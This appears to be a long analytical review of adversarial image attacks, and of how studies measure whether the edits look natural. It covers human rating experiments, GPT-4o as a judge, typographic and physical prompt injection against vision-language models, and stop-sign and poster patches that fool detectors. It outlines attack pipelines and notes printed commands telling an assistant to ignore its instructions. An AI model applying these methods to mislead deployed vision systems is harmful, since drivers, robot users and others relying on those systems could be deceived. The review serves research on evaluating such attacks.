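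Two tests of cAdv gave 47.3% and 16.9% on scales where 50% means that people cannot tell the edited image from the original. Both attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The three-second limit in the first test probably explains part of the difference. The question asked may also explain part of it, because someone who finds a repainted wall realistic may still be able to tell which version a computer changed when they see both side by side.

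### How SCOOTER selects and tests its raters

Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website for paid online studies, under the title "How good are you at detecting modified images?" Participants first took a colour-vision test, reading the digit in each of five pictures or reporting that there was none. One mistake disqualified them. They then read instructions with examples and had to identify the modified photograph in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these practice edits with an ordinary photo editor to avoid training people on any particular attack.

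In the main part, each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 edits made by a single attack. The photographs were chosen at random, so participants usually did not see both an edit and its original. They rated one photograph at a time on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for "unsure", and spent six to eight seconds on each on average.

Six further images checked whether participants were paying attention. Three were badly corrupted photographs, which participants had to rate as modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Participants who failed two of these checks were excluded. In the first experiment, 128 people accepted the invitation and 74 remained. The colour test removed 17, the practice pairs 16 and the attention checks five, and another 16 left or had technical problems. Many of those who failed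 the colour test never chose the "no digit" answer, which suggests to the researchers that some were careless rather than colour-blind.

The six experiments collected 17,300 ratings of edited photographs and another 17,300 of real ones. Unlike the AdvCam survey, they therefore show how often people distrust an unedited photograph.

In the instructions, participants were told that greyscale pictures and pictures with unusual colouring or unusually sharp edges count as modified, and that real photographs from the early 2000s can look poor or have yellowish indoor light. Correct answers also raised participants on a leaderboard, which gave them a reason to decide either way instead of answering "unsure".

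### Testing for similarity

Suppose that edits average 0.5 points below real photographs and that the standard error of this gap, its typical error due to chance, is 0.4. A significance test then gives a p-value of about 0.21, so the difference is not significant. But the data are also compatible with a true gap of more than one point, so they don't show that people are unable to tell the edits from real photographs. A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to find one.

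An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the two groups differ by more than a chosen margin until the data show otherwise. Fazlija and colleagues use the standard method of two one-sided tests. With d for the average rating of real photographs minus that of edits, and SE for its standard error, the tests calculate

t_L = (d + 0.2) / SE and t_U = (d − 0.2) / SE.

t_L tests whether the true gap is above −0.2, and t_U tests whether it is below 0.2. In a large study at the usual 5% level, an attack passes only if t_L is above about 1.65 and t_U is below about −1.65. In the example, t_U is 0.75, so the attack fails.

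The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results in the other direction. If the gap is 0.1 and the standard error only 0.02, the difference is highly significant in an ordinary test. But the attack still passes, with t_L at 15 and t_U at −5, because people rate the edits only slightly lower, by too little to matter.

Fazlija and colleagues calculated the standard error with a statistical model that accounts for each person rating a different sample of photographs. To choose the margin of 0.2, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and looked at how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups. In the experiment with the most variation, the group average ranged from 0.748 to 1.114, or almost 0.2 either side of the overall average of 0.921. The margin therefore reflects how much the ratings vary by chance, not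 how much suspicion an attack can raise and still succeed.

The simulation probably understates that variation, because groups of 50 drawn from only 61 or 74 people share most of their members. Correcting for the overlap raises the standard error of the average from about 0.03 to about 0.06.

### The size of the gaps

All six attacks failed the test.

| Attack | Success rate | Edits | Real photographs | Gap |
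|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.984 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.593 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.716 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.386 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.106 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.870 |

AdvPP did best. Its edits averaged −0.519, compared with 0.587 for the real photographs, a gap of 1.106 and more than five times the margin. Natural Color Fool's gap was 2.716, more than 13 times the margin.

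The attacks left different visible flaws. SemanticAdv tended to make photographs greyish, cAdv added distinct patches of colour, and Natural Color Fool often tinted the whole picture. DiffAttack produced unnaturally smooth textures and damaged any writing in the photograph. AdvPP sharpened edges slightly and deformed backgrounds.

For each attack, the test of whether the gap was below 0.2 gave a p-value of 1.000. Fazlija and colleagues treat these non-significant results as evidence that the gaps exceed 0.2. Their conclusion holds, because a p-value so close to 1 means that the reverse test, for a gap above 0.2, would be highly significant. But a non-significant result alone does not show that a gap is large, and treating it as if it did is close to the mistake that equivalence testing is meant to prevent.

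The distinction matters more for a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which comes from the framework that won the 2021 ImageNet contest. It succeeded on only 3.6% of the photographs, which left 108 edits for 50 new participants to rate. The edits averaged −0.518 and the real photographs 0.487, a gap of 1.006, and this attack failed the test too. But the published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.21, which is so large that even an attack with no gap would have failed, with a t_U of about −0.95.

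The six main experiments may also have been rather small for this purpose. For AdvPP, the published figures imply a standard error of at most 0.13. If the standard error was 0.1, an attack with no true gap would have passed only about 28% of the time. This does not change the result for any of the seven attacks, whose gaps were all above one point, but a future attack could fail even if people cannot see its edits. A failed test should therefore be read together with the size of the gap.

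The gap also depends on how people rate the real photographs. Their average rating was between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the six main experiments, but it fell to 0.715 beside ACA's edits and 0.587 beside AdvPP's, although the photographs came from the same collection. Participants in those two experiments also took longer, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 or 19 in the others. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that harder edits made people less sure of everything, and they count this in the attacks' favour. That seems reasonable, but it means part of AdvPP's lead comes from distrust of real photographs. If people had rated those photographs 0.92 and the edits the same as before, AdvPP's gap would have been 1.44.

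Second place depends on the measure. SemanticAdv's edits received higher ratings than ACA's, but ACA had the smaller gap. SemanticAdv, the simplest attack, from 2018, therefore did about as well as ACA, a diffusion attack published five years later, and better than DiffAttack.

Fazlija and colleagues' figures suggest a trade-off between an attack's success rate and how well it escapes notice, although they conclude that the two are unrelated. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.82, and a value that high would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The most successful attack was the most obvious, and the two least successful were the hardest to notice. The attacks differ in many other ways, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within a single attack, AdvPP. When they raised c from 5 to 20, AdvPP's success rate against an ordinary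 ResNet-50 rose from 84.5% to 91.3%, and the share of pairs in which people mistook the original for the edit fell from 31.2% to 25.4%.

### GPT-4o's ratings

Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o a written version of the participants' instructions, without example pictures, and had it rate each photograph separately on the same scale. They counted a rating as correct if it was above zero for a real photograph or below zero for an edit.

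| Photographs | Number | GPT-4o's average rating | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2,966 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| SemanticAdv | about 420 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | about 910 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | about 2,730 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | about 1,340 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | about 240 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | about 1,270 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

(The numbers of edits follow from the success rates, since the study kept only edits that misled the victim model.)

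GPT-4o missed most of the AdvPP edits, while people, on average, put the same edits on the "modified" side of the scale. On an equal mix of real photographs and AdvPP edits, GPT-4o would have been right about 63% of the time. A researcher who relied on it alone could have concluded that AdvPP edits usually look real.

GPT-4o did much better at comparing attacks. When the six are ranked by the gap between the ratings of real photographs and edits, the rank correlation between GPT-4o and people is 0.83. Both gave AdvPP the smallest gap, and the main difference was that GPT-4o gave DiffAttack the largest. GPT-4o's gap for AdvPP was 1.31 points, slightly larger than the human one. Its low score of 29.5% therefore depends partly on the researchers' cut-off of zero. GPT-4o gave most real photographs the top rating, so a stricter cut-off would have caught more of the edits.

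Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a preliminary check, and the figures support this. An attack that GPT-4o easily detects is probably obvious to people too, but people may still notice attacks that it misses.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failure on AdvPP is weak evidence about what current models can detect. The researchers published their images, human ratings and prompt, so others can repeat the test. Running it on all 9,890 photographs would have cost roughly $16 at the mid-2025 price of about $0.0017 per photograph.

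### Why the metrics preferred the most obvious edits

The researchers also calculated eight measures that compare each attack's edits with the real photographs. One was the Fréchet distance, which is widely used to judge image generators. A network first converts every picture into a list of features. For each of the two collections, the method records the average list, μ, and a table, Σ, of how the features vary together. The distance is then

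‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The result is 0 if both collections have the same averages and the same variation. The Fréchet Inception Distance is the version that uses features from a particular older network, and Fazlija and colleagues used a newer one.

Two other measures were also distances between the collections, and four measured how much the collections overlap. The eighth, TOPIQ, is a full-reference metric. The researchers ranked the six attacks on every measure, gave five points for first place and none for last, and added up the points. Natural Color Fool came first with 31 points. SemanticAdv and DiffAttack had 21 each, cAdv 19, AdvPP 17 and ACA 11. So the attack that people found most obvious scored highest on the metrics, and the two with the smallest gaps, AdvPP and ACA, scored lowest.

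The Fréchet distance ranked the attacks in nearly the reverse order of the human ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.94. It was 147 for Natural Color Fool and 1,865 for AdvPP. Fazlija and colleagues call this alarming because so many papers use the measure as their main evidence of realism.

However, the number of edits may explain much of the reversal. The Fréchet distance tends to be larger for small collections, because a few hundred pictures are not enough to estimate how so many features vary together. Small collections also show fewer kinds of object than the full set of 2,966 photographs. Natural Color Fool had over ten times as many edits as AdvPP, and attacks with more edits generally had shorter distances. Attacks may therefore have scored better largely because they succeeded more often.

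The DiffAttack paper supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance for 1,000 photographs per attack and got 62.6 for DiffAttack and 70.9 for Natural Color Fool. This matches the order in which people ranked the two attacks. A set of 1,000 unedited photographs scored 57.8, so a distance well above zero does not by itself mean that pictures look fake. A fair comparison would need the same number of edits per attack, made from the same originals.

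### Metrics for single images

A second analysis avoids the problem of collection size. The researchers calculated 15 full-reference metrics for each edit and compared them with the edit's average human rating. TOPIQ agreed best with the ratings overall. Its rank correlation with them was 0.459 for SemanticAdv and 0.267 for DiffAttack, but only between 0.09 and 0.14 for Natural Color Fool, AdvPP and ACA, and slightly negative for cAdv. Another metric did better than TOPIQ on two of the attacks, but the highest correlation there was only 0.169.

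Noise in the human ratings may have lowered some of these figures. The study collected 3,050 ratings of Natural Color Fool edits across 1,839 images, fewer than two per image. If a single rating was as reliable as in the painted-car study of Li and colleagues after they removed the outliers, even a metric that perfectly predicted people's true average opinion would reach a correlation of only about 0.7. But each AdvPP edit received about ten ratings, and TOPIQ's correlation there was still only 0.097, so the metrics don't seem to capture what people notice in those edits.

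Some newer papers on diffusion attacks still report metrics of this kind. *SCA* (2024) compares attacks using SSIM, LPIPS, PSNR (a measure of average pixel error) and a score based on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The first three were among the 15 metrics that Fazlija and colleagues tested. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) requires an edit to be "naturally similar" to the original and notes that no pixel norm can enforce this. Researchers still have to choose how to measure natural similarity, and that choice can reverse the ranking of attacks.

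The metrics are the cheapest option because the software is free and they need only computing time. GPT-4o costs at most $4.90 per attack, even if the attack succeeds on every photograph. A SCOOTER study, including payments to people who fail the checks, costs about £215 ($293) per attack, or about 60 times as much as GPT-4o. This is still modest compared with the effort of making the edits. ACA, for example, needs about two and a half minutes per photograph, or about 124 hours on a graphics processor for the full set.

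### Did the victim model force larger edits?

The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 that its developers had hardened by training it on adversarial noise. The researchers also chose photographs that this model classified correctly with high confidence. Both choices made errors harder to cause and may have forced the attacks to make larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues note that the recolouring was more conspicuous than in the original papers. They suggest that the hardened model is one reason and that the original papers may also have printed their best examples.

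A model that is harder to fool affects the attacks differently. SemanticAdv allows larger changes of colourfulness as it goes on and stops at the first successful shift, so a harder model leads to stronger colour changes. AdvPP uses a fixed strength, and the main effect on it was fewer successes. With c at 5, it misled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 84.5% of the photographs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but the hardened one on only 8.1% in SCOOTER. People rated only the few successful edits, which may also have been the ones that changed the photographs most.

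Fazlija and colleagues ran the finished edits through four ordinary classifiers to test whether their results depend on the victim model. They found almost no relation between how real an edit looked and how many of the four it misled, and they conclude that the ratings are not specific to one model. But all of those edits were made to mislead the hardened model, so the analysis cannot show how edits made against an ordinary model would have looked.

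The experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides evidence on this because it attacked an ordinary ResNet-50. People still identified the edit in about 97% of the Natural Color Fool pairs, 83% of the cAdv pairs and 69% of the AdvPP pairs with c at 5, the same order as in SCOOTER. Their task was easier because they could see the original beside the edit, so we can't tell from these percentages how large the gaps would have been in SCOOTER. But the results suggest that the hardened model made the failures worse without causing them. Bhattad and colleagues' 47.3% for cAdv is evidence against this, but people had only three seconds to look. Repeating SCOOTER with an ordinary victim model would answer the question, at least for the attacks that rarely succeeded against the hardened one.

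### Raters who were looking for edits

Participants knew they had to find modified photographs, and the instructions listed signs to look for. Someone who comes across one of these pictures on a website has no such warning.

Dividing a gap by the typical spread of the ratings gives a figure roughly comparable to d′, the measure of how well people can tell edits from originals. The result is about 2.5 for cAdv and, using the spread of ratings across all six experiments, about 0.9 for AdvPP. Without a warning, a viewer with the same ability who suspects only 1% of ordinary photographs would still suspect rather more than half of cAdv's bold recolourings, but only about 8% of AdvPP's edits.

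The ratings measure perceived modification, not plausibility, so participants also had to mark down greyscale pictures. This may have counted against SemanticAdv, which tended to produce greyish ones. Similarly, a rater who had just read that unusually sharp edges are a sign of editing could mark down an AdvPP photograph even if every object in it looked normal and belonged in the scene.

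## Words written into a scene: plausibility scored by ChatGPT

An attacker can also mislead a model by writing a word into the scene. In this typographic attack, the model relies on the word over what the picture shows. In one experiment, a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in text, was asked the colour of a towel. The towel was white, but the word "gray" near it pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

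*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper about household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with first describing the effect in CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text. It also cites a test of 99 vision-language models on *SCAM* (2025), a collection of photographs of real scenes containing handwritten words. The words lowered accuracy by an average of 26%.

Writing should suit an attacker who wants an edit to look ordinary, because streets, shops and kitchens are full of it. Both the lettering and the meaning of an added word have to fit the scene. But people can read the word too, and if it also convinces them, as STOP did in the survey by Ma and colleagues, the edit isn't adversarial.

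### "Veggies" above a freezer

Earlier typographic attacks usually put the word at the centre of the picture or in a white margin. Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *SceneTAP*, had GPT-4o plan the edit instead. Write V for the victim model, I for the image and q for the question. The attack adds a text t in a region R to make a new image I′, and it succeeds if V(I′, q) = t, so the victim has to give the planted word as its answer. With U for GPT-4o and a for the correct answer, the steps are:

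1. Choose a word: t = U(I, q, a). It should be short, wrong and believable as an answer to the question.
2. Choose a surface: R = U(I, q, a, S), where S is a set of numbered regions that another program has marked in the photograph. GPT-4o also reviews its plan and moves words away from surfaces that rarely carry writing, such as grass or faces.
3. Render the word: I′ = G(I, t, R, τ), where G is TextDiffuser, a diffusion model that draws text into pictures, and τ is a short caption from GPT-4o that describes the change.

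The paper's main example is a photograph of a freezer with an ice-cream advertisement on its door and the word HIELO, Spanish for "ice". The question offers two answers, and the wrong one is "vegetables". GPT-4o shortened this to "veggies" and chose to place it on the wall above the freezer, and TextDiffuser drew it there.

A wall above a freezer is a reasonable place for lettering, but the word fits less well because it is English in a scene with Spanish writing and names vegetables above an advertisement for ice cream. A shopper who couldn't see inside the freezer might still believe a well-made label. Cao and colleagues did not ask people their questions, so we can't tell how often the planted words would have misled people too.

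They also printed the words for four scenes, stuck them up in the planned places and photographed the scenes again. The printed words still misled models, but these demonstrations included no record of what passers-by thought.

### Wrong answers with and without the attack

Cao and colleagues used three datasets. TypoD-base has two-choice questions about objects, their attributes and number, and common sense. LingoQA has open-ended questions about driving scenes, and VQAv2 supplied 500 open-ended questions about general photographs. They attacked ChatGPT-4o and three open models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. The table gives averages over all four models.

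| Added text | "Success", two-choice questions | "Success", open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 45.7% |
| At the centre | 29.1% | 48.5% |
| In the margin | 26.4% | 47.1% |
| SceneTAP | 44.3% | 64.0% |

(The open-ended averages follow from the individual results. Cao and colleagues give slightly different ones, such as 62.1% for SceneTAP. MiniGPT-v2's results for attributes and for counting are also identical in all four conditions, which is probably a copying error.)

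The open-ended figures cannot be success rates as the formula defines them. The rate is 45.7% even without an attack, when there is no planted word for the model to repeat, so the figures must include ordinary wrong answers. SceneTAP raised the rate by about 18 points. If it corrected none of the existing errors, it turned about a third of the right answers into wrong ones.

ChatGPT-4o was harder to mislead than the open models. Across all six sets of questions, its rate averaged 15.8% without added text, 23.4% with text at the centre and 33.8% with SceneTAP.

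The researchers added the steps one at a time to see what each contributed, using LLaVA as the victim model. Planning the word helped on open-ended questions, where the attacker can choose among many wrong answers. Moving the word from the centre to a relevant place also helped. Refining that placement for naturalness then lowered success slightly, though it stayed higher than with the word in the centre. Rendering the word to match the scene raised success again. The researchers measured only success in this experiment, so the results don't show how much the refinement improved naturalness.

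The improvement from rendering is surprising, because making an edit look more natural usually weakens it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in newer models in *FusionAudit*. They tested 18 open-weight models on charts, documents and photographs, and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly before the edit, to keep ordinary errors out of the success rate. The models that combine vision and language most closely could read a pasted-on wrong answer 81.0% of the time when asked to, but adopted it only 11.6% of the time. Pasted text misled these models on 13.2% of the questions, compared with 28.2% when an image editor drew the same wrong answer as if it belonged in the picture. In the oldest group of models, pasted text was more effective, misleading them on 26.5% of the questions, compared with 15.3% for text drawn to match the picture.

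Text that looks like part of the scene may therefore help an attacker fool the model as well as people. But the image editor could also change the text's position and size, so the matching style may not explain the whole effect. The study included no human ratings of how well the text fitted the scene.

### The ten points of the Naturalness Score

Cao and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o check each edited picture against ten criteria worth one point each. The total is the Naturalness Score, or N-Score. Seven criteria concern realism: lighting, shadows, perspective, depth, surface texture, edge sharpness, and blending without signs of manipulation. The other three are that the surface, the font and the colour suit the scene.

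None of the criteria covers whether the word makes sense where it is, whether it is a normal size, or whether an observer would suspect a trick. The word "Veggies" above a freezer full of ice cream could therefore earn all ten points. The criteria are also weighted equally, so a word written across someone's face in perfect light and perspective would lose only one point for the surface, the same as a sign in a slightly unsuitable colour.

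SceneTAP's average N-Score ranged from 4.72 on object recognition to 6.14 on counting. Text at the centre scored between 0.77 and 3.28, and text in the margin between 0.07 and 2.01. SceneTAP did much better than text added with no attempt to fit the scene, but its average edit still failed four or five of the ten criteria. Cao and colleagues describe pictures that score 9 or 10 as seamless and those that score 0 to 2 as highly unnatural. SceneTAP's scores are roughly in the middle of this scale, so they do not support the paper's claim that its text blends in seamlessly.

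Neither the SceneTAP paper nor its supplement compares the N-Score with human ratings. The supplement arranges example pictures by score and cites the more natural look of the higher-scoring ones as evidence that the score is reliable. A few selected pictures cannot show how often ChatGPT-4o and people would disagree. A later paper, *Not What You Asked For*, describes SceneTAP's text as "visually natural to human observers", although the SceneTAP study had no human raters.

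*STELLAR* (2025), a paper on editing text in photographs, shows how such a check can work. Five speakers of each of three languages rated pairs of images from 1 to 10 for how similar the text's colour, font and background were. The researchers then calculated rank correlations between these ratings and the matching parts of their metric. The raters agreed well, with a reliability of 0.95 to 0.98 for the average of five people. That implies about 0.78 to 0.89 for one person, compared with 0.34 in the painted-car study. People may agree more easily about a font than about whether a car is "natural and beautiful", although the pairs in *STELLAR* may also have varied more than the cars did.

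The N-Score also lacks a reference point, because ChatGPT-4o did not score any genuine writing. *SCAM* would supply one, since it includes photographs of real handwritten words, clean photographs of the same scenes, and versions with the words added by computer. If ChatGPT-4o gave the real handwriting about 6 points, SceneTAP's edits would be nearly as plausible as real writing by this measure, but if it gave 9.5, they would be much less plausible.

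### Averaging success and naturalness

Cao and colleagues combine their two measures into a Comprehensive Score, or C-Score:

C = (success rate + 10 × N-Score) / 2.

The results for object recognition show what this average conceals.

| Victim and attack | Success rate | N-Score | C-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, SceneTAP | 7.8% | 4.72 | 27.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o, text at the centre | 6.4% | 1.32 | 9.8 |
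| LLaVA, SceneTAP | 39.4% | 4.72 | 43.3 |
| LLaVA, text at the centre | 43.8% | 1.32 | 28.5 |

SceneTAP against ChatGPT-4o and centred text against LLaVA get almost the same C-Score, 27.5 and 28.5. SceneTAP rarely works against ChatGPT-4o but looks moderately natural, while centred text works almost half the time against LLaVA but looks pasted on. An attacker would want the centred text if nobody will see the edit, but might not want either if the edit has to get past a guard.

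Against ChatGPT-4o, SceneTAP's C-Score is 17.7 points higher than that of centred text. Only 0.7 of these points come from SceneTAP's higher success rate, and the other 17.0 come from the naturalness scores that ChatGPT-4o itself assigned. Against LLaVA, centred text misled the model more often than SceneTAP did but still got a lower C-Score.

An edit that looked perfect but never misled a model would get a C-Score of 50, which is higher than SceneTAP's score against ChatGPT-4o on any of the four two-choice tasks. On LingoQA, 47.1% of ChatGPT-4o's answers counted as attack successes even when the photographs were unedited. If unedited photographs received the full ten points, their C-Score would be 73.6, compared with 63.75 for SceneTAP.

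The paper also reports the success rate and the N-Score separately, which avoids having to weight them but doesn't show whether the edits that misled the model were the ones that looked natural. The N-Scores are the same for all four victim models, evidently because all four were tested on the same edited pictures. The 4.72 for object recognition therefore also covers the 92% of edits that failed against ChatGPT-4o.

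An attacker needs joint success, the share of pictures in which a single edit both misleads the victim and looks natural enough. If "natural enough" means an N-Score of at least 8, SceneTAP's joint success against ChatGPT-4o is at most 7.8%. For centred text against LLaVA, it is at most 16.5%, because with an average N-Score of 1.32, no larger share of pictures can score 8 or more. For SceneTAP against LLaVA, it could be anywhere from zero to 39.4%. It would be near zero if the successful words were mostly the large, conspicuous ones, and the averages don't rule this out. Multiplying the two measures instead of averaging them would give a score of zero to an edit that never works, but it still wouldn't show how often the same edit both misleads the victim and looks natural.

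The researchers had the data to calculate joint success, since each picture had an N-Score and an answer from each victim. Another way is to filter the pictures first. *EnvTrap* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous scenes for robots that does not involve text, admits a scene only if all five volunteers find it plausible. A scene that one person in ten would find implausible passes this test 59% of the time, and one that three in ten would find implausible passes 17% of the time. Any success rate is then measured only on scenes that people have individually accepted.

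### GPT-4o as planner, judge and victim

GPT-4o planned SceneTAP's edits, and ChatGPT-4o both scored them and was one of the models attacked. This overlap could distort the N-Score in three ways. First, the planner looked for surfaces likely to carry writing, and the judge awarded a point for a suitable surface, so that point partly measures the model's consistency with itself. Second, the planner and the judge may share errors. If GPT-4o overestimates how often people write on freezers, neither step will catch the mistake. Third, the words were chosen to mislead models like the judge. If they mislead it into classifying the freezer's contents as vegetables, it may rate "veggies" as more fitting.

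A good reply is that GPT-4o planned the words but a different model drew them, and most of the criteria concern the drawing. GPT-4o also revised its plan before the drawing stage, without access to the scores. Repeating the process until a picture scored well would be a more serious problem, but that was not possible here. The scores of around 5 out of 10 are not flattering, and few people would dispute that text in a white margin looks less natural than text drawn onto a wall.

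This reply makes the ranking of the three attacks credible, but not their absolute scores. It would also be less convincing in a comparison of two attacks that both fit their words to the scene, because a slight preference for one planner's choices could decide the order.

A crossed experiment could settle the matter. Two models from different developers, A and B, would each plan edits for the same photographs, and the same program would draw all of them. Both models would then score all the edits. With s_A(B) for the average score that judge A gives to B's edits, the quantity

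[s_A(A) − s_A(B)] − [s_B(A) − s_B(B)]

should be close to zero if neither judge favours its own plans. If A gives its own edits 6.0 and B's 5.0, while B gives both 5.5, the result is 1.0. At least one judge then has a bias, and human ratings of the same pictures would show which one. To find out whether the planted words sway the judge, the experiment would also need copies of each picture with a harmless word of the same length in the same place.

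### Paper bags, street signs and whiteboards

Later studies also put text on things that normally carry it, but only some measured how well the text fit the scene. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, printed commands to an AI assistant on paper bags, books, posters and screens. They state that such carriers look natural and don't arouse suspicion, but a command telling an assistant by name to ignore its instructions is unusual even on an ordinary paper bag. Their ten volunteers rated only how clearly they could read the text, from 1 to 5. Legibility is different from plausibility and may even conflict with stealth, because a command that is easy to read is also easier to notice.

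In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced words in 5,111 photographs, many of them street views, and asked 20 models where each photograph was taken. When the new words named a place on another continent, the median error rose from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. The researchers rated 120 of the edits themselves. The new text averaged 4.00 out of 5 for naturalness, with a standard deviation of 1.26. With that average, a standard deviation this large requires some scores of 1 or 2, so some edits clearly failed to look natural. The researchers did not rate any unedited signs for comparison. A person might also trust a street sign when guessing a location, so some of these edits may mislead people as well.

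The most thorough measurement comes from Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, who placed whiteboards, notes and billboards with written instructions in simulated offices, homes and streets. One model, the critic, helped choose each position by scoring

J = Y − 0.3V,

where Y is 1 if the text misled the victim and 0 if it didn't, and V runs from 0 for a fully plausible position to 1 for an implausible one. A successful position scores at least 0.7 and a failed one at most 0, so plausibility matters only between positions with the same outcome. This formula guides the search, but Li and Chen report success and plausibility separately. A different model judged the final result, to avoid having the critic evaluate its own choices.

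Twelve people also rated 270 images on a scale from 1 ("completely artificial") to 7 ("perfectly realistic"), with about two ratings per image. Li and Chen's method averaged 4.63, compared with 3.89 and 3.70 for two simpler ways of choosing a position. On average, the model judges put the three methods in the same order. This is encouraging, but the orders would match by chance one time in six, so comparing the scores image by image would be a stronger test. The 270 images did not include ordinary whiteboards, so we don't know how realistic people would have found a harmless object in the same simulated rooms.

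In a separate check, Li and Chen kept the objects in the same positions and changed only the text. The model judge's average score was 78.6 out of 100 with the misleading instructions, 81.3 with neutral text of the same length and 74.0 with no text. The misleading wording therefore did not raise the score.

However, the judge's criteria covered physical details such as support, size, lighting and shadows, but not whether the object belonged in the scene or what a person would think of the message. In one example, a whiteboard in a suburban street has an instruction written on it for the model to call the place a library. A passer-by could find the whiteboard realistic and still think it odd that it was there.

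ChatGPT's plausibility scores varied somewhat with the wording. A blunt command to ignore earlier instructions scored 61.5 and misled the victim model 66.9% of the time, while a sign that only welcomed visitors to the library scored 67.8 and misled it 44.6% of the time. People asked whether the sign looked suspicious would probably see a much larger difference between the two.

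## Printed patches and logos: plausibility scored inside and outside the attack

Researchers have also built attacks around pictures that people take for decoration or advertising, such as a poster at a bus stop, a picture card on a table or a company logo. In the poster study, a language model scored each patch for plausibility during the attack, and the program revised patches that scored low. In the studies of picture cards and logos, the scoring came after the attack and did not influence the edits. This timing affects how strong the scores are as evidence of plausibility.

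### Stop signs that only a detector sees

The poster attack builds on earlier work by Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*. They asked image generators for a stop sign, but with something changed that people use to recognise one, such as its colour, shape or wording. The result might be a blue square with the word "hello" on it. Object detectors still found a stop sign in many of these pictures. The researchers named this the natural denoising diffusion (NDD) attack, after the type of generator. The attack succeeds if the detector reports a stop sign but people do not. It is the earlier image-generator attack in Ma and colleagues' survey of road signs.

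Sato and colleagues recruited 82 people on Prolific and asked them whether a given object was in each picture. According to the supplement, they first showed everyone three real photographs, then three generated pictures for each instruction. All the generated pictures had misled at least one detector. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the better of the two generators they tested.

| Picture | Stop sign | Horse | Fire hydrant |
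|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 65% | 82% | 88% |
| Generated, nothing changed | 56% | 59% | 57% |
| Shape changed | 19% | 7% | 1% |
| Colour changed | 11% | 14% | 31% |
| Lettering changed | 7% | – | – |
| Pattern changed | 25% | 2% | 48% |
| All of these changed | 8% | 7% | 2% |

Changing the lettering cut the share of people who saw a stop sign from 56% to 7%, but cut the average detection rate of five detectors only from 98% to 88%. Ma and colleagues later found the same reliance on lettering when they tested their own attack on 100 people. When they removed the lettering, 19% still recognised a stop sign, compared with 28% to 37% when they removed the shape, the colour or the pattern.

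Sato and colleagues conclude from the 7% that the attack is "stealthy to 93% of human subjects". But people answered a question about the label, so the attack counts as stealthy whenever someone sees no stop sign, even if they see something bizarre rather than an ordinary poster. A blank sheet of paper would presumably score 100% on this measure.

At most 4% of people saw the intended object in pictures from BigSleep, the older of the two generators. In the paper, the researchers take this as a sign that BigSleep's pictures are far from realistic, but in the supplement they take it as confirmation that the pictures are very stealthy. The yes-or-no answers are compatible with both interpretations.

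The 65% for real photographs is also strangely low. Ma and colleagues, who reused the question, quote it as asking whether the image contains a "real" stop sign, and the questionnaire was titled "AI Images' Realism Survey". Some people may have recognised the sign but answered "no" because they thought a computer had made the picture. These answers would count towards the attack's stealth even though the disguise had failed. The wording can't fully explain the low figure, since 90% accepted a genuine sign when Ma and colleagues asked the same question, but the title may have made people more distrustful.

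Each percentage for a generated picture also depends on only three images. In Ma and colleagues' survey, which used other images from the same kind of attack, 26% of respondents saw a stop sign, compared with the earlier 7%. Only 18% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, which is a much closer measure of plausibility than the 93%.

The detection rates were also measured on pictures by themselves. When Ma and colleagues resized and rotated NDD pictures and pasted them into photographs of other scenes, the pictures misled eight detectors only 15.3% of the time on average. An attack meant for the street therefore has to be designed for its surroundings, both to mislead the detector and to look as if it belongs there.

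### A poster for a particular street

*MAGIC*, a paper from December 2024, describes a program of the same name that makes a patch for one scene. Its developers had pasted NDD patches into street photographs and found that many stopped working. Some also ended up in absurd places, because a patch that could pass for an advertising board in one photograph could hang in the sky at the same coordinates in another.

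The program uses GPT-4o in three roles, each with its own instructions:

- Generation: GPT-4o writes a description of a patch, and an image generator draws it.
- Placement: GPT-4o receives the street photograph, divided into numbered regions, and chooses a position and size for the patch.
- Examination: the victim detector processes the combined picture, and a language model gives it a naturalness score from 0 to 1. If the patch fails, GPT-4o suggests how to change it, and the program starts another round.

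Write I for the photograph with the patch in it, D(I) for the detector's confidence in the wrong label and E(I) for the naturalness score. The program accepts a patch only if

D(I) ≥ θ and E(I) ≥ δ,

where θ and δ are thresholds that the developers set. A well-placed poster that the detector ignores fails this test, and so does a glaring one that works. This is a better rule than averaging success and naturalness, as SceneTAP's combined score does, because the same patch has to meet both conditions.

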